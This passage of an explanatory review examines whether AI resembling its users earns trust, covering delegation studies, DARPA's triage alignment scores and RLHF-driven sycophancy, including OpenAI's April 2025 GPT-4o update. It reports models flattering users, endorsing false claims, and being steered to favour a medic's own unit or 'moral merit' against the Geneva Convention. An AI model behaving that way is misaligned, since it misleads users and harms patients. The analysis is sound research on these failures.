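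Across the new tasks, participants no longer preferred the adviser that shared their values but made opposite decisions. The adviser that matched both their values and their decisions had been 8 points behind it and was now 6 points ahead, although the new lead was not statistically significant. Participants may want a challenge when they are still deciding and more predictable decisions when they hand over a task. They also had less information, because they saw no replies to the new tasks and had to rely on the advisers' earlier recommendations.

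More people refused every adviser as the advisers gained control, with refusal rates of 12% for consulting, 27% for drafting and 38% for acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable, because it used the same six tasks. Participants whose questionnaire showed the strongest preference for some values over others were especially likely to refuse. In choices about drafting, the third with the strongest preferences refused 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

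Participants who were willing to let an adviser act alone chose the three advisers about equally often, with no clear preference for the fully matched one. This suggests that shared values are not enough to make people delegate. Participants may have cared more about keeping control, or about who would be responsible for a mistake. The choices were hypothetical, so the study measures willingness to delegate rather than actual delegation.

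### The case for AI that reasons as its user does

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should learn how to build AI that reasons like the person it serves and reports that reasoning faithfully. They call such systems cognitively aligned. They claim only that some people and institutions may refuse to let any other kind of AI act for them when the stakes are high, not that cognitively aligned AI is always best.

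Keswani and colleagues argue in part that people may find familiar reasoning easier to follow, because they tend to interpret other people's thinking by comparison with their own. A doctor who follows an AI's reasoning has a better chance of seeing where it will fail. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested directly whether likeness makes explanations easier to understand, but they cite some supporting evidence. In one study, dermatologists trusted a system for diagnosing melanoma more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. They also cite work in which military medics were more willing to delegate to systems that seemed to decide as they would.

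A person who lets an AI make a moral decision on their behalf may also want it to act for reasons they accept, even if different reasons would usually lead to the same decision. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must let an AI choose which dying patient will get a kidney. If two systems would make similar choices, the doctor might still prefer the one that makes them the way the doctor would when calm and rested.

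The proposal is to match how users would reason when calm and rested, with enough time and information, which may differ from how they reason at the end of a night shift. A system that reproduced a tired doctor's decisions, mistakes included, would agree with her more often but be less cognitively aligned, so her past decisions cannot be the only standard. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says that candidates from many kinds of college deserve a chance but mostly picks graduates of elite universities. A system trained on the manager's choices would learn that preference. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing managers such conflicts and asking how the system should resolve them.

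Building these systems is difficult even when people know how they want to decide. A language model's explanations often don't match the process that produced its answer. Simpler models are easier to inspect but may not reason as people do. Many add up weighted factors, whereas people in interviews often describe using cut-offs, such as ruling out any patient above a certain age.

Critics argue that trust should rest mainly on performance, and that a system need not think like anyone. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is one of the most important considerations, but reply that reasons still matter in some settings and that cognitive alignment need not make a system less accurate. Whether alignment reduces accuracy probably depends on which version of the user the system resembles. A system that weighs and overlooks the same symptoms as a doctor will miss what she misses, as the human-like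 adviser did. If it instead reasons as she would after a week with the patient's file, it could correct her, but someone must then work out what she would have concluded, which neither she nor the system can look up.

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans to find out what people want from AI. The survey described three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its decisions. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third explained itself accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person".

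About 87% of participants could imagine preferring the AI with human reasoning in some situation. For five of 16 specific uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting, a statistically significant majority preferred it. Participants were most likely to have no preference about tasks such as predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. People therefore seem to care about an AI's reasoning mainly when a decision involves values or could seriously harm someone.

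Participants also rated how important particular qualities were in AI for self-driving cars and for allocating kidneys. Most considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would if they had enough time and information, and another quarter called this very desirable.

Participants' choice among the three systems is weaker evidence than it seems that people prefer an AI like themselves. The description of the preferred AI mentions a thoughtful, informed person, who could judge better than the participant and reach different conclusions. The other AI that explained itself sounded alien by comparison, so participants may just have wanted sensible reasoning they could follow.

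Because the survey stipulated equal accuracy, it also cannot show how much accuracy people would give up for human reasoning. A patient might prefer human reasoning when nothing else differs, but choose a system that reasons differently if it makes 5% fewer mistakes. Hospitals and patients are likely to face this choice, because real systems that reason differently will seldom be equally accurate.

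### Likeness in conflict with competence

Most of these studies either held competence fixed or used questions with no right answer.

| Study | What resembled the user | Competence of the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Errors | Two levels of accuracy, each combined with every pattern of errors |
| Lu and Yin, first experiment | Decisions | Fixed at 70% in the first set of cases |
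| Lu and Yin, second experiment | Decisions | 50% or 80%, combined with high or low agreement |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Decisions | Two equally accurate models |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Ethical values | No right answer |
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez | Confidence | Equally well calibrated in the three main groups |
| Park and colleagues | Decisions and reasons | No right answer |
| Keswani and colleagues' survey | Reasoning | Equal by stipulation |

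Only Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment and Lu and Yin's second one let us compare a system that resembles people with a more accurate one that does not. In the former, raising an adviser's accuracy to 84% increased the share of opposing advice that participants took by about 18 percentage points, and making its errors human-like increased it by about 15. On these estimates, participants would take opposing advice only slightly more often from an adviser that was right 84% of the time but did not err like a human than from one that did and was right 60% to 76% of the time.

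Competence outweighed similarity more clearly in Lu and Yin's second experiment, where participants saw the model's accuracy as a single figure instead of having to work it out from a series of right and wrong answers. But each participant in both experiments worked with only one system, so none had to choose between an adviser that resembled them and a better one that did not, as participants did in Marks and colleagues' experiments with coloured shapes.

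## Alignment scores as predictors of trust in DARPA's triage programme

In 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began In the Moment, a research programme that uses likeness to a human decision-maker as a route to trust. It studies systems that would decide which battlefield casualties to treat first, with nobody checking each decision. The announcement, quoted in Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm*, describes key human attributes as "the basis for trust in algorithmic decision-makers". DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states a testable hypothesis that a particular person will be more willing to delegate difficult, high-stakes decisions to an algorithm that developers can align with that person.

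### Decisions without an agreed answer

Developers usually test a system by comparing its answers with the right ones. This works for a self-driving car, because everyone agrees what a red light means, but less well for triage, where two experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first without either making a mistake. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced the programme, describes difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and people face uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values.

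The programme took its approach from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA planned to give trusted humans hard triage scenarios, record the spread of their responses and see where an algorithm's responses fell.

The analogy is imperfect because an organ has a real edge, and comparing an outline with those of many radiologists limits the effect of any one radiologist's mistakes. The programme's later experiments match a system to one person, so the system also takes on that person's peculiarities.

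The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), the programme's manager, Matt Turek, notes that AI researchers often treat technical performance, such as a system's error rate, as the basis for trust. In the Moment focuses instead on human attributes, including risk tolerance, rule following, expertise and values.

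### From a medic's choices to an alignment score

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers first measure a medic's attributes, such as the priority the medic gives to saving as many lives as possible. The medic reads a series of scenarios and picks a course of action in each. A medic who scores high on this attribute might treat several moderately injured patients before one who is severely injured if more people would survive that way, while one who scores low would treat the worst injured first, even if fewer survived. Because nobody chooses with perfect consistency, Cohn and colleagues represent each attribute as a distribution of responses across scenarios.

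*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts to steer a language model towards or away from an attribute. Its dataset has 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, with each option labelled high or low on an attribute. The prompts define an attribute and describe how someone high or low in it behaves. To make the model's choices steadier, the team also collected five answers under the target prompt and five under the opposite prompt. They counted each of the first five as a vote for the option chosen and each of the second five as a vote against it.

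Without steering, a version of Meta's Llama 2 chose the high option about half the time. With both techniques, it chose the target option 83% of the time when the target was high and 86% when it was low.

A model earns as much credit on this measure for moving away from an attribute as for moving towards it. One of the six attributes is fairness, and Hu and colleagues explain that a lack of it can mean favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status. A model steered towards low fairness therefore scores higher when it picks the unfair option.

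Kitware, which built these systems, describes a later method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper on this method, likewise defines the correct choice as the option closest to the target.

The next step is to calculate how alike the medic and the system are. Cohn and colleagues compare the medic's distribution of responses, P, with the system's, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

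JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here D(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] over the possible responses x, and measures how far P is from M, the average of the two distributions. A lower divergence between the medic's and the system's choices means closer alignment. Suppose every scenario offers a choice between saving more lives and treating the worst injured. If the medic and the system both choose to save more lives 80% of the time, the divergence is 0. If the medic does so 80% of the time and the system 20%, it is about 0.28. If one always does and the other never does, it is 1.

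This kind of score compares general tendencies, so the medic and the system can get a high score without agreeing about each patient. If each chose to save more lives in half the scenarios, but in opposite halves, their distributions would still be identical.

Finally, the medic reads decisions made by several unnamed decision-makers, rates how much they trust each one and says which they would delegate to. In Cohn and colleagues' studies, participants did not know whether a person or an AI system had made the decisions, which stopped their opinions of AI from affecting the ratings. A medic in the field would know, and knowing might lower their trust, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

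### Results with medics and civilians

Cohn and colleagues first tested the method with 32 clinicians, including military medics, emergency physicians and paramedics. They measured two attributes: the priority given to saving the most lives and the priority given to patients who could expect a good quality of life afterwards. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers thought they had used too few scenarios (about 12 per attribute, when their preliminary work suggested 30 to 50) and that participants had found some of the situations unclear.

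They then ran another study in which participants saw a severity score for each patient's injuries and the options the system had rejected. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. When they recalculated that study's alignment scores with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

Each of these changes was reasonable, but researchers who revise a measure after a disappointing result and reapply it to the same data are more likely to find a relationship by chance. The new method therefore needed to be tested on new participants.

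In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report stronger evidence from a study with different attributes. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and present results for 64. They measured four attributes.

| Attribute | What it measures |
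|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How far someone prioritises patients by how closely they are associated with their own military unit |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far someone prioritises looking for more casualties over treating the current ones |

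The researchers assessed each medic and found the settings that matched the medic most and least closely. The medic then rated decisions by an aligned system, a misaligned one and an unsteered baseline. Alignment and trust had statistically significant correlations of 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several.

Alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (the square of their correlation). If both measures were normally distributed, the more aligned of two randomly chosen systems would get the higher trust rating about 57% of the time. Unstructured job interviews predict job performance about as well as alignment predicted trust. Individual ratings are noisy, so the true relationship could be stronger, but most of the variation in ratings came from something other than alignment.

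The medics' choices between systems were much more one-sided. When asked to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, 85% is also the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60%.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Some medics rate everything highly and others rate nothing highly, which weakens the correlation but does not affect a choice between two systems. Even a slight preference can decide a forced choice, so the 85% shows that the preference was common, but not that it was strong or that medics would have delegated at all if they could have refused. Many of Park and colleagues' participants refused when given the option.

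McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute scores predicted how medics behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated and evacuated first. The scores therefore seem to measure more than how people answer written questions.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants made choices in triage scenarios, then rated a decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario. The alignment score was 1 for the same choice and 0 for the opposite.

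Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation with trust was 0.15 among the 218 participants recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among the 45 recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which corresponds to about 2% and 5% of the variation.

Some of this relationship may come from the questionnaire, which asked about both the decision-maker's trustworthiness and its alignment with the participant's own approach. People who had just seen a decision-maker choose as they did would naturally agree with the statements about alignment, whether or not they trusted it more. The participants also lacked the training to judge the medicine, so agreement was one of the few things they could use to assess the decision-maker, as in Lu and Yin's first experiment.

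Two other publications address the same question. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a four-page conference paper that shares two authors with McVay and colleagues' study. The journal article *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) states its main finding in its title. Much of the evidence comes from people working on the programme, so replication by an outside group would make it more convincing.

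### Why shared values can justify delegation

Even a strong correlation would show only that medics trust systems that resemble them. The best argument for doing so is that some triage decisions depend on values. Suppose a medic can save either two people who will live with severe disabilities or one who will recover fully. More medical knowledge will not settle which is better. If the medic has to hand over the decision, it makes sense to prefer a delegate with the same priorities, just as someone choosing a person to make their medical decisions might pick a relative who shares their outlook over a stranger who knows more medicine.

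*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this reasoning works. In its model, a principal must decide whether to delegate decisions to an agent, and each chooses whatever they expect to have the best result by their own values. Whether the principal should delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and which acts are available to it (its *reach*).

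Suppose first that the two have the same values and the same options. The principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she *totally trusts* the agent's beliefs, which means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

where E(X) is the agent's estimate of X and E_π is the principal's own expectation. If a medic learned only that the system expected a plan to save at least four of six casualties, the medic would have to expect at least four survivors too. The same would have to hold for every other estimate the system might make.

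The requirement is even stricter when values can also differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the principal should hand over every decision only if the agent would share any preference she had between two acts after learning exactly what it believes and wants. They conclude that this requires near-perfect alignment. Their conclusion supports DARPA's concern with values, especially for a system that works without supervision.

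The requirement is much weaker for a limited set of decisions. In one example, a principal has no idea whether it will rain and must decide whether to bet on it. The agent's forecasts are too cautious. It always rains when the agent puts the chance at 60% and never rains when the agent puts it at 40%. The principal should let the agent decide, whatever the price of the bet. But she would disagree with some of its choices, because it would refuse an expensive bet on rain that she, knowing its record, would accept.

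Greater reach changes which decisions come up. For example, a system that monitors thirty casualties at once might notice that one is getting worse while a medic would still be examining the second. The principal then has to compare the results she expects from the decisions she would face with those she expects from the decisions the agent would face. Herrmann and colleagues show that she can expect better results from a capable agent with somewhat different values than from a perfectly aligned one with fewer options. People already delegate on this basis when they hire a financial adviser who charges more than they would like.

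Shared values matter more in triage when more decisions depend on them. Suppose a medic can delegate 100 decisions to either of two systems. The first always follows the medic's values but gets only 70% of the purely medical decisions right. The second gets 85% of those right but follows the medic's values only half the time. If 20 of the decisions depend on values, the first system makes 76 good decisions by the medic's own standards and the second makes 78. If 40 do, the first makes 82 and the second 71. The first system becomes the better choice once about 23 of the decisions depend on values, assuming all decisions matter equally. An alignment score measures only how closely a system follows the medic's values, not its medical accuracy or how many decisions depend on values.

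*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) considers a principal who designs an algorithm and must decide when to delegate a case to a human agent, who has extra information but may have different aims. Delegating helps if and only if the principal would make the same decision as the agent with the agent's information. In this model, the principal can do worse by delegating to a better-informed agent, so competence does not always make up for different values.

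In the programme's experiments, the medic and the system respond to the same kind of written scenario, so a difference between them may well reflect their values. On a battlefield, the system might disagree because it has detected internal bleeding that the medic missed. The medic would want it to disagree in that case, but an alignment score, which measures similarity, would count the disagreement against the system.

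### Medical competence was not varied

None of these experiments varied the systems' medical competence. McVay and colleagues compared aligned, baseline and misaligned systems, Cohn and colleagues compared systems with different attributes, and Smith and colleagues varied agreement and explanations. The results therefore cannot show whether medics would choose an aligned system over a more competent one, or whether they would notice that the aligned system was less competent.

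On one slide, McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence, aligned to expert decision makers". This is reasonable if another test has already established that the system is competent. Otherwise, it is risky to assume competence, because a decision with no single right answer can still have many wrong ones. Medics may disagree about whether to treat the sickest patient or the one most likely to survive, but they still need to identify those patients correctly.

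The scenarios make poor medical judgement hard to detect. Hu and colleagues gave their models a short list of plausible options, so a model had little chance to make an obvious medical mistake. A model could also get full marks for a correct choice with bad reasoning. In one scenario, six casualties arrive and the medic has only an inexperienced colleague to help. If the medic treats three patients and the colleague treats the rest, the medic's patients have a high chance of survival and the colleague's have a low one. If they treat all six together, everyone has a moderate chance. Llama 2, steered towards avoiding risk, correctly chose to divide the patients. But its explanation was that treating them together would probably lower the overall survival rate, which does not follow from the scenario.

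Medics might also have preferred the aligned system because it made better medical decisions. If most of them thought that injuries should count for more than blame, then most of their aligned systems put injuries first, as a good triage officer probably would. McVay and colleagues report that the aligned and baseline systems differed more in alignment than the human participants differed in their attribute scores, so the medics may have been fairly similar to one another. A system that decided like a typical medic might have earned nearly as much trust as one matched to the individual, but the study did not test such a system.

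### Favouring patients from one's own unit

Affiliation focus is a preference for patients connected to the medic's own unit. If a medic has this preference, the system that scores highest for alignment with them will also favour those patients. The medic may well trust that system more because it treats the people they would have treated, but this gives patients from outside the unit no reason to trust it.

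The law of war restricts such preferences. Under the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949), only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. The online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that nationality does not justify priority. A medic who treats a lightly wounded friend before a badly wounded enemy breaks this rule, and so does a system that copies the medic's choice.

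Merit focus raises the same problem. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft. An unsteered model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were more serious. When the researchers steered it to reward good conduct, it treated the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit". They present this as successful alignment, and by their measure it was, but a medic who made the same choice between wounded soldiers would violate the Convention.

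The rule does not cover everything medics disagree about. If two patients need treatment equally urgently, medics have to choose between them on non-medical grounds. Medics can also reasonably disagree about how much danger to accept or whether to leave a patient to look for others. McVay and colleagues do not report a separate correlation for each attribute, so it is unclear how much of the extra trust came from these legitimate differences and how much from preferences that the law forbids.

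Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems could amplify individual biases. A medic who cares greatly about quality of life, for instance, might give patients with severe disabilities a lower priority. The researchers recommend that such systems complement official medical doctrine rather than override it. A system that followed this advice would match the medic only where doctrine leaves room for judgement. The alignment score would have to exclude all other decisions, or it would penalise the system for following doctrine when the medic does not.

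### Who counts as a trusted human

DARPA's launch statement refers repeatedly to "trusted" human decision-makers but does not say who trusts them or why. In McVay and colleagues' study, each participant served as the model for the aligned system and then judged it, so the trusted human was whoever took part. Participants' jobs are some evidence of competence, but the study does not report whether they were good at triage. A poor medic would get as close a match as a good one, and might trust the system just as much.

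Cohn and colleagues also treat the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness because it correlates with trust and willingness to delegate. But the correlation is evidence only that people trust aligned systems more. To show that aligned systems are trustworthy, researchers would need evidence about the quality of the systems' decisions from a source other than the medics the systems were built to match.

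DARPA has not settled which people AI systems should be aligned to. Its podcast page *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) asks what makes a person trustworthy and whether it matters that AI systems reflect such people's preferences and ethics. In its 2025 FAQ, DARPA acknowledges that it still needs to understand what to align systems to.

A triage system could be aligned with someone other than the medic. In the launch statement, Turek argues against building fixed values into a system because a commander's intent can change, which suggests that the commander's priorities might count for more than the medic's. Keswani and colleagues would match a system to how a person reasons when calm and rested, which could differ from the choices that person makes in a timed scenario. The patient has the most at stake but may be unconscious and unable to complete an assessment.

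McVay and colleagues mention a possible future system that would bring a patient's own priorities for life and treatment into medical decisions. The argument from shared values is much stronger there, because the system would resemble the person who has to live with the result.

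## Whether metrics of likeness reward mimicry

A developer who can measure how closely a system resembles its users, or how much they trust it, can use the result to decide which version to release. Some versions may then win through mimicry, without deciding any better. The argument that this will happen has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People trust a system more when it resembles them.
2. Common metrics score either the resemblance or the trust that comes from it.
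3. Developers select the systems that score best.
4. Matching a person is easier than deciding better than they do.
5. Selection therefore favours mimicry.

Likeness in opinions or decisions does raise trust, but there are exceptions. Matching users' personalities had no benefit in Eder and colleagues' experiment, agreement combined with praise seemed less authentic in Sun and Wang's, and many of Park and colleagues' participants preferred opposing advice. These exceptions don't stop the metrics from rewarding mimicry. If users dislike open flattery, a developer who selects for trust will probably end up with a system that agrees with them in ways that are harder to notice.

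### What an agreement rate measures

Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions is right with probability p, and a system is right with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For every percentage point the system gains in accuracy, agreement rises by 2p − 1 points, where p is the person's accuracy. The agreement rate therefore ranks independent systems in the right order as long as the person is right more than half the time, and a developer without an answer key could reasonably use it. If the person is right less than half the time, the ranking reverses.

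Even when it works, agreement is an inefficient measure. With p = 0.7, improving a system's accuracy from 80% to 90% raises agreement only from 62% to 66%. A developer would have to run both versions on about 650 cases for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. If the developer had the right answers, about 100 cases would be enough.

The bigger problem is that a system's errors stop being independent of the person's once it can predict what the person will say. The table shows how different systems fare when the person is right 70% of the time.

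| System | Is right | Agrees with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, as accurate as the person | 70% | 58% |
| Independent, more accurate | 90% | 66% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 70% |
| Copies the person in half of cases, otherwise 90% accurate | 80% | 83% |
| Always copies the person | 70% | 100% |

Suppose a metric scores a system by how often it agrees with a person who is right in 70 of 100 cases. A perfect mimic scores 100%, while a system that makes no mistakes scores 70%, because it disagrees whenever the person is wrong. A system can score above 70% only by repeating some of the person's mistakes. To score 95%, it must repeat at least 25 of the 30, because at most 70 of its agreements can come from the person's right answers.

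There is also a limit that doesn't depend on how the errors are related. Let b be the share of cases in which both are right. Both are then wrong in a share 1 − p − q + b, so agreement equals 1 − p − q + 2b. Since b cannot be larger than the smaller of p and q,

agreement ≤ 1 − |q − p|

A system that is right 90% of the time can agree with a person who is right 70% of the time in at most 80% of cases. If a system and a person agree in 95% of cases, their accuracy must be within 5 points of each other. That is reassuring if the person is excellent, but discouraging if the system was supposed to improve on them.

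The limit still holds when a question has many possible answers, because two people who are both wrong may then give different answers, which can only reduce agreement.

In medicine, a gap in accuracy already limits how often an AI system and physicians can agree. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, presented MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis step by step. Jeong-min Park reports in *Better than a doctor* (2026) that it was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches were right on 36%. If MAI-DxO and the physicians faced the same cases, they could agree on at most 53% of them.

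If their errors were independent, MAI-DxO and the physicians would agree on between 30% of cases (if they never made the same wrong diagnosis) and 41% (if their diagnoses matched whenever both were wrong). A system that copied the physicians would agree with them on every case and get 64% of the diagnoses wrong. The physicians were generalists, and a specialist who solved more of the cases could agree with MAI-DxO more often. On emergency cases, where the accuracies were 80% and 47%, agreement could be at most 67%.

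### Whether people's preferences reward agreement

Few developers train a chatbot directly on its agreement rate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is more common. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a second model (a *reward model* or *preference model*) to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This method will encourage mimicry only if people tend to prefer responses that agree with the user.

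*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that metrics of likeness reward mimicry to some extent. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices between the responses. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

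But users are often right, and a good response will then agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. They then compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, for three datasets.

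| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is for agreement with claims that deserved it. In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. This seriously weakens the idea that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter because people like flattery for its own sake.

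The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on responses. Its voters strongly preferred responses that endorsed invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which are close to the personal conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. People from five countries compared responses for Community Alignment, and they slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. The results may therefore depend heavily on who compares the responses and what the researchers ask them to consider.

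Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many valid claims might learn that agreeing earns a reward, and then agree with invalid claims as well. They examined the preferences without training a model on them, so they could not tell whether this happens.

### How training can amplify a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference for agreement makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In their idealised account, training changes the probability of each response according to its reward:

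new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a user states something false, and before training the model endorses it in a share s of its responses. Let w₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) for the endorsing responses and w₀ the average for those that correct the user. After training, the share that endorse the false claim is

s·w₁ / (s·w₁ + (1 − s)·w₀)

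If the model initially endorses the claim 30% of the time and w₁ is twice w₀, training raises this to 46%. If all endorsements earn one reward and all corrections another, doubling β squares the ratio of the weights, which raises the figure to 63%. A slight preference in the reward can therefore have a large effect under heavy optimisation.

The same formula supports two replies to the mimicry argument. If a model is already competent enough to endorse the false claim only 1% of the time, that rate rises to 2% when w₁ is twice w₀, so competence gives some protection. And if corrections earn more reward than endorsements, training makes the model less sycophantic.

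Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's wrong answer above correction of it. For each factual question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had another model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On the questions where endorsements had scored higher, the selected response was sycophantic more often when there were more responses to choose from. On the remaining questions, which were the majority, the same procedure favoured truthful responses.

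Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results when they optimised responses with the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what the user liked.

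Selecting for approval can therefore reduce sycophancy but still leave much more of it than selecting for truth would. In another test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions, generated 4,096 responses to each, and had Claude 2's preference model pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses it picked were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

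### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company choosing a system based on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

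OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of what went wrong. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an A/B test before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

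This is good evidence that developers select systems on approval, even when experts have doubts. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI had combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, and gave only an early assessment of how each contributed.

The withdrawal could also count against the mimicry argument, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and gave up a version that its metrics favoured. But this version was conspicuously too agreeable, and a model that was only a little too agreeable might have done equally well in the A/B test without attracting complaints.

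OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch. Sycophancy has persisted across the industry. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* reports on a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses change over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

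### How hard it is to match a person

A chatbot often needs no skill to match its user's opinion, because the user has just stated it. When the user hasn't, a little background information about them can be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Adding a paragraph about the user before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the user and not just to the extra text.

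The effect was positive for all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can evidently build a model that uses a profile without giving in to the user much more often. These figures come from messages written to provoke sycophancy, and the rates in ordinary conversations could be very different.

The models also gave in more readily to users who sounded unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from these users, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to other views. Closed-minded users most need correcting, but they may also be the most likely to give a correction a thumbs-down.

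Predicting decisions takes more work than echoing opinions. To imitate a doctor, a developer needs a record of her past cases, but a hospital will usually have one, and it grows every day. Finding out which of her decisions were right is slower and more expensive. This difference is the main reason to expect mimicry to be easier than improvement.

Mimicking people isn't always easier than being right. It would be much harder to make a calculator reproduce a child's mistakes in arithmetic than to make it get the sums right. People are also inconsistent, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose a doctor's usual decision is right 74% of the time, but she departs from it in 8% of cases because she is tired or distracted. Her own accuracy is then about 70%. A system that always predicts her usual decision will agree with her 92% of the time and be right in 74% of cases, which is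 slightly better than she is. Mimicry of this kind can improve on her accuracy, but only by removing her lapses.

### AI judges

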